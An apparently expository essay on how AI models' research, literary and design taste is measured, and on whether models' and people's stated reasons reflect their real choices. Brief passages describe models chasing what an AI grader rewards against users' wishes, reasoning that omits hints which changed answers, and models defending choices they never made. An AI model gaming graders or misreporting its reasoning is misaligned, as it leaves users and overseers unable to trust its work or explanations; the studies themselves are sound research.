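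Some of the models' errors seem to come from dwelling on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, though the instructions told both researchers and models not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Random guessing would get about nine. A score that low suggests that the model was applying some other standard quite consistently. Consistent with this, hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

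Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a given researcher tended to like. Sibley's man without taste relies on a similar shortcut when he collects rules about what other people call delicate.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 per cent, the two made different predictions, such as whether a technique would generalise, which an experiment could in principle settle. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. These differences are much closer to private taste, and no amount of experimental results would remove them.

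### Experiments with a score at the end

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a model's research taste by its numerical scores on eight typical AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so that the first model's programming skill would not affect its score. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

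Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. The multiplier is the amount of computing the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

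Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from different tasks with a geometric mean. For example, multipliers of 0.5, 2 and 8 on three tasks give 2, the cube root of their product, even though the expert was twice as efficient on the first task. The actual multipliers often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks. The model completed seven and refused the other. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage in one way, because it set the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt.

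None of this required much originality. Another model sorted 540 of the models' final entries by how new their methods were and found none with an invented component. The experts' entries had none either. Of those, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe and 8 per cent changed part of a known method. Working for forty hours on one processor may have made invention difficult.

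The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varies when nothing has changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Most scientists would consider this habit good taste, but Opus 5.5's predecessors and relatives also lacked it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An expert who read its plans would probably mark it down for this, yet its efficiency was close to the experts' or higher (1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81).

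### Why the two tests disagree

The contrast appears within a single model. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on the proposals, but on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks it was about as efficient as the best expert, with a multiplier of 1.12.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In *TasteVal*, testing a bad idea uses some computing time but returns a number that the model can use to choose its next experiment. A judge of proposals gives one verdict and gets no feedback on it. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on those four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts always had scores, so it is unknown how much worse they would have done without them.

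The models may also have been right about the proposals and the researchers wrong. The researchers agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, each was right about 87 per cent of the time, and a model that agreed with them 60 per cent of the time was right only about 64 per cent of the time. The models could be the better judges only if the researchers shared many mistakes. They may share some, since all ten came from one fellowship and one research centre. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so there are no results to show whose judgments were correct.

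Kanke comes closest to separating these explanations, because he had every proposed experiment run. Six models each read seven recent papers, proposed five small experiments per paper, and ranked them. The model's first choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but it was not measurably better than the one the model had written down first. This suggests that the models are weak at choosing experiments before they get any feedback, whatever human experts may think. The evidence is imperfect because three language models judged the experiments' value.

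Results also need interpreting. Each model in Kanke's study stated in advance what result would count as success. Reviewers judged that four versions of one experiment all supported the same idea, yet three met their threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference and the fourth missed its threshold of 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 and passed them about half as often (25 against 52 per cent). Reviewers more often found the GPT models' ideas non-obvious, so counting successes would have favoured the more cautious ideas.

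### Picking the question

Research involves choosing a problem as well as designing an experiment for it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), the political scientists Andy Hall and Andy Myers separated the two. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics and paired more than 260 of the proposals with condensed papers by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field and Hall's former adviser. Doctoral students and language models compared the pairs without knowing which text was Snyder's.

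GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9 per cent of the time, while those of nearly all the models released in 2026 beat his more than half the time. The comparison favours the models a little, because some of his papers are decades old and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. But the models mostly lost when the question was whose study would teach more about something important.

However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. This is compatible with an overall preference for Snyder's questions. Two graders could each prefer his question 70 per cent of the time but differ over which ones, and so agree no more than chance would produce. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a clear enough idea for a model to aim at.

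Researchers can also score a choice of question against what a research community does next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. As a group, the models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the particular approaches that people went on to pursue. Blinded experts gave the lowest marks to the ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models were not passing over those approaches for better ones. However, this evidence again relies on expert judgments of ideas that nobody has tried.

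Some researchers now train models on such signals directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) measures taste by citation counts, which are plentiful and free to collect. Citations reflect what other scientists found useful, but also what was fashionable and who was already famous. A model trained on them could predict attention very well, much as a scorer trained on contest votes predicts popularity. Training on the outcomes of experiments, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but is only possible where somebody has run the experiments.

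### Stories and slop

No experiment can show which of two stories is better, so researchers score literary judgement almost entirely by agreement with people, and the result depends heavily on which people they choose. *LitBench* (2025) took 2,480 pairs of short stories from Reddit, where readers' votes had already picked a winner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best judge not trained for the task, chose the winner 73 per cent of the time, and models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78 per cent. Vote totals do not show how often any two readers agree, so the highest score a model could reach is unknown.

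Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu got a much worse result in 2025 when they tested models on 4,729 judgements about writing quality from five collections. Most general models, including some that were excellent at reasoning, barely beat guessing. A model trained on such preferences reached 74 per cent accuracy. Outside the test, when it picked the best of several revisions, nine experienced writers preferred its choice 66 per cent of the time. The large gain from training suggests that the models could already detect the relevant qualities in a text but did not weigh them as these judges did.

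"Slop" is a recent word for something readers say they recognize on sight. It usually means bad text or pictures that machines produce easily and in large quantities. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues interviewed experts in writing, philosophy and language technology, turned their answers into a list of qualities, and had annotators mark passages. Judgments of whether a whole text was slop were partly subjective, but they correlated with faults that people can name, such as incoherence and irrelevance. Readers' sense of slop can therefore be at least partly explained.

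People can be remarkably good at recognising machine-written text. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used language models for writing judged whether 300 articles were written by humans or machines, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. They had picked up the skill through practice, and they relied on words that models use often as well as on qualities that are harder to define, such as formality and originality. Recognising slop is a different task, because people can write it too and machine prose can be good. A slop detector trained on last year's machine prose could learn which words were common in it and then miss the next model's slop, which has different ones.

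### Graphic design

Design has its own dataset called TASTE, unrelated to the safety proposals. Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* reports that two separate groups of five professional designers judged the output of four image generators on nine criteria, including typography, layout and colour harmony. The AI judges that most teams use did not agree with the designers. Having two groups lets the researchers check that designers agree with one another by more than chance before they attribute the disagreement to the AI judges.

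Amplify Partners, an investment firm with a stake in the business of collecting such judgements, argues that the aim should be to find "the people whose judgments are most predictive of quality" rather than to estimate what an average person thinks. That is sensible if quality can be measured by something other than judgement. A checkout page can be tested by its sales, and a road sign by how many drivers take the right exit. But a record sleeve can be tested against little except other designers' opinions, so a search for exceptional taste may find only the people who agree most with those already in charge. The firm admits that it is hard to tell real judgement from personal preference.

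### Whether taste will stay human

During 2026 these results became part of a wider argument about what will be left for people to do. One side holds that taste comes from long practice among other people. Collins's view of social knowledge is an older version of this. Hall and Myers use the economist Alex Imas's idea of a "relational good" to suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it. If so, they could value the identical question less when it came from a model.

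Others expect models to acquire taste as they acquired programming. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap they measured. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When they put this trend into a published forecasting model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, the estimated chance that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress in AI rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

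The social view can explain why models still lag at choosing what to study, but it has trouble explaining why the experts lag too. If a community passes on a shared sense of quality, its members should agree. The safety researchers working alone did not agree to any useful degree, and neither did the doctoral students judging questions. A defender could reply that scientists don't normally judge a proposal in ten minutes, and that people with a few years' experience are still acquiring taste. That reply is fair, and someone could test it by giving senior researchers a week to judge the proposals.

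The idea of a relational good is harder to test with blind comparisons, because graders who don't know who wrote a question cannot favour it for being human. The models' questions still lost under blind conditions, so the graders must have disliked something in the questions themselves, or at least in how the models wrote them up.

Fiction gives the learning view its best support. In a preregistered 2025 study, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had trained writers and language models imitate 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models were given only instructions and examples. Once the researchers had trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model for both quality and style. The trained models met a standard that nobody had written down. However, the passages were at most 450 words long, and a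 model that imitates an author also borrows that author's taste.

The rapid doubling is weaker support than it looks, because it measures how quickly models reach a given score. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The proposals test shows no clear improvement with newer models, though its margins of error could hide a slow one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but low in wisdom, and very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly even where the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards scores.

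So far, models have made the most progress where people have already decided what to measure. Anthropic, for example, had Claude train other models on its own to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls such work "number-go-up" tasks and says people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and why. Laboratories seem to leave such decisions to people. A risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which Kanke cites, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

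That could reflect caution as much as a lack of taste in the models. A laboratory could test this by having experts and a model rank the same proposals, then funding a random sample that includes some the experts rejected. Otherwise the rejected proposals never produce results, and nobody learns which of them the experts should have funded.

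## Asking the model to put its judgement into words

An expert who rejects a proposal can usually give reasons, and so can a language model. If those reasons caused the verdict, a builder could collect them and have much of the definition that people cannot supply directly. The builder has to test them first, because people sometimes confidently give reasons that cannot have caused their choices.

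### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once. Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones.

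Most participants then explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who did not know which choices were real found these reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons participants gave for their real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so they evidently remembered something of their real choice.

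The effect has held up well, though its size varies. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean sample noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps at once. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) offered 180 supermarket shoppers jams and teas from jars with a hidden second compartment. The shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *The right face at the wrong place*, a computerised version by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), people accepted 77 per cent of swapped faces. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants detected 34 per cent of swaps with neutral faces and 18 per cent with sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, children choosing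 between toys noticed more than half of the swaps, while adolescents noticed only about a tenth at once.

People who compare chatbot answers for a living may be no better at noticing swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online choose between pairs of answers, and they noticed 9 per cent of the 200 times the answers were swapped. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of why a rater chose an answer, though the recorded choices may still be right, since nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work.

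Some of the reasons people give for their choices are accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights that best fitted their actual choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants were not just inferring their weights from what they had chosen. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

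The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues supplied the attributes. People can apparently report how they weigh qualities that somebody has already named. To explain a tacit concept, such as what makes one face more attractive than another, they have to name the qualities themselves, which is a different task.

### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let 43 female students choose a poster to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. Before choosing, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their choice of degree. Of the students who gave reasons, 14 out of 22 took a painting, compared with 20 out of 21 of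 the others. About 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and temporarily adopt the opinion those reasons imply. For example, it is easier to explain why a cat is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. The sample was small, and the difference of 32 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points.

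A better-known experiment from 1991 found the same with strawberry jam. Students' ratings correlated with trained tasters' ratings at 0.55 normally and at 0.11 when the students had to give reasons. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their ratings, so they may have relied on poor memories. Five people who gave reasons straight after each jam agreed more closely with the trained tasters, though five is too few to be conclusive.

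Builders often ask raters to justify their scores, hoping to make them more careful. For a concept like beauty, this may shift the scores towards whatever is easy to describe. Builders could more safely collect the scores first and the reasons afterwards, or ask only one of two groups for reasons and compare the groups' scores.

### Testing a model's reasons

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict. This is easier to test in a model than in a person, because a tester can run the same case again with one thing changed. Suppose a model scores a vase 6 out of 7 for delicacy and gives the slim neck as the reason. The tester thickens the neck in the picture and changes nothing else. If the score stays at 6, the slim neck probably was not the cause. The tester then changes something the explanation left out, such as a famous factory's mark on the base. If removing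 the mark lowers the score to 4, the explanation omitted a cause.

If changing a feature leaves the score the same, that feature may still have mattered. The vase's slim neck and thin walls might each be enough to earn it a 6, in which case thickening the neck alone would not change the score, but thickening both would. Causes the model's explanation omits are harder to rule out, because a tester can try only the ones that come to mind.

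In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out causes of their answers by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated principles with the principles implied by their choices in detailed scenarios, and found that small changes of context could substantially alter those choices. It excluded Claude, one of its three models, from this comparison because Claude stayed neutral when asked about its principles.

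Wu also tried a version of the photograph trick on fifteen language models. Each model chose the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then defended it as focused and clear.

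The models had an advantage over people because they could reread their first explanation in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, DeepSeek R1 accepted the false choice 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Wu takes this as evidence that models detect the false choice by matching text. That seems right for some models, but the rise was significant in only four of the fifteen, and six corrected the mistake nearly every time in both versions.

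A model's reply can also omit something measurable inside the model. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers replaced a word in a model's own output and let the model continue. All 19 models became less certain in their predictions, but they remarked on something odd in only 1 to 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model. Almost no replies stated that somebody had substituted a word. The models whose uncertainty rose most were not the ones that remarked on it most often. This is only weak evidence that the models know more than they can tell, because a model can be uncertain about the next word without knowing that someone has tampered with the text.

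### A model's ratings of its own state

Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, compared models' numerical ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with separate probes of the same states in their activations. During everyday conversations between a model and a simulated user, Martorell asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. Models tend to repeat one or two digits, so Martorell used the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

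The first version of the study, from March 2026, was encouraging. Ratings and probes shared 12 to 54 per cent of their variance in a small Llama model, depending on which state was measured, and up to 93 per cent in a larger one. A later revision, covering eight models, is much more negative. The model's state just before the question accounted for only 2.0 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and its state after the question for 13.6 per cent. Asking the question had changed the state, much as writing down reasons changed the students' choice of poster.

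Steering a model along one of these directions changed its rating as expected, so the ratings carried some information. But a rating often followed the probe for a different state more closely than the probe for its own. It was also almost as closely related to the model's rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant". Models with up to 27 billion weights were no better at reporting the specific state. The probes are imperfect too, and much larger models might do better. For now, a builder who wants to know whether a model represents a vase as delicate should measure its activations before asking it.

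### Habits that models can describe

Models are better at describing habits they acquired in training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of a habit, such as preferring risky gambles, without text describing it. When asked about themselves, the models described the habit correctly, for instance by calling themselves bold.

Very little has to change inside a model for this to happen. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a grid of weights W fixed and trains only two lists of numbers, u and v:

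new weight in row i, column j = Wᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ.

For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, that is 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Adding a single direction to the activations reproduced the whole behavioural effect. This suggests a simple explanation, in which one internal state makes the model both choose gambles and describe itself as bold. The description would be true, but the model would not have had to examine its own choices to produce it.

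*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested more detailed reports by training GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or holidays. The choices followed randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet, and the models could then report these weights accurately. This is good evidence because a model could not guess random weights from what people usually want in a flat. Training the models to explain their choices made the reports more accurate, even for decisions outside that training. As in Morris and colleagues' study of people, though, the attributes already had names.

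### From choices to written criteria

A builder can avoid relying on anyone's account of their own reasons by treating reasons as guesses and testing them against choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this for choices between pairs of texts:

1. A language model looks at each pair and the person's choice, and proposes criteria that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
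2. A program groups criteria with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one criterion at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining criterion to every pair, and answers that it favours the first text, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. The program discards criteria that don't help or that apply to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few.

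With 65 pairs, a criterion that is right on 30, wrong on 12 and irrelevant to the rest scores 18. One that is right on 5 and never wrong scores 5, but the program discards it because it applies to under 8 per cent of the pairs. Discarding such criteria protects against accidental matches, but it also removes rare exceptions. For obscenity, it could easily remove the exception for medical books.

In the final test, a language model is given the list and judges pairs that were not used to produce it. Findeis and colleagues took people's choices between chatbot answers and used 65 pairs to extract the criteria and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with the list as without it. This result is little evidence about the quality of the list, because the model's judgements already matched most of these preferences.

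They therefore reversed every choice, treating the answer people had rejected as the better one, and extracted a new list. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27 per cent of the time without a list and 66 per cent with one. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much the criteria recover. A judge that matches the reversed choices 27 per cent of the time would match them 73 per cent of the time by always answering the opposite. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the list recovered

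(66 − 50) / (73 − 50) = 0.70

of the advantage over guessing that GPT-4o's own unwritten judgement, turned upside down, would have had. The larger test gives 0.69. About three-tenths of what the model could already detect was therefore lost when it had to work from a short list. The loss may be greater for subtler concepts, since these choices partly concerned whether an answer was helpful.

Findeis and colleagues call the list a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the choices. Two different lists can predict the choices equally well, so a list that predicts well may not contain anyone's actual reasons. If polite answers also tend to be longer, a criterion about politeness may predict the choices of raters who care only about length. To find out which factor matters to the raters, a builder would again have to change one at a time.

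Another approach takes the criteria from inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that scores answers using the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which raises or lowers the score. GPT-4o named the features. One responds to structured technical content and another to ethical matters such as privacy and respect. The names help a builder notice an unwanted preference, but they describe topics more than rules, so a name like "ethical considerations" is not enough to grade an answer by.

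### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can also learn a concept from a machine through examples, without written criteria. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts that human chess lacks and chose positions that showed each one clearly. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four did better on new positions that showed the same concepts.

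Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with strange positions. Still, this is the best case so far of tacit knowledge passing from a machine to people. The players learned from examples, without a definition, much as a student might learn to see delicacy from a critic who points at one vase after another. The teaching is also easy to check in chess, because a strong program can evaluate the moves. If a model taught people a new kind of beauty, there would be no comparable way to check what they had learned, and they might only learn to predict the model's judgements.

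### Why a list that predicts may not be a definition

A definition should settle new cases even for someone who does not yet have the concept. Findeis and colleagues' lists don't clearly meet this standard. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing when it used the lists that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed choices. Claude models used one of these lists more successfully, with some loss of accuracy. GPT-3.5 may have been bad at following instructions to prefer worse answers, but either way the verdicts depended on which model applied the list as well as on the list itself.

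A longer list would predict better, and one with thousands of weighted entries might match people's judgements nearly as well as those judgements match one another. Even such a list would not refute Sibley's claim that no set of ordinary features guarantees delicacy, because a list can predict very well and still have exceptions.

How people treat the exceptions matters more than how many there are. Once chemists had defined acids, people corrected their judgements to fit the definition. But if a list calls a vase delicate and everyone who looks at it finds it clumsy, they will conclude that the list is wrong. A court or a company could decide to follow the list anyway, but it would then be applying a new concept under the old name.
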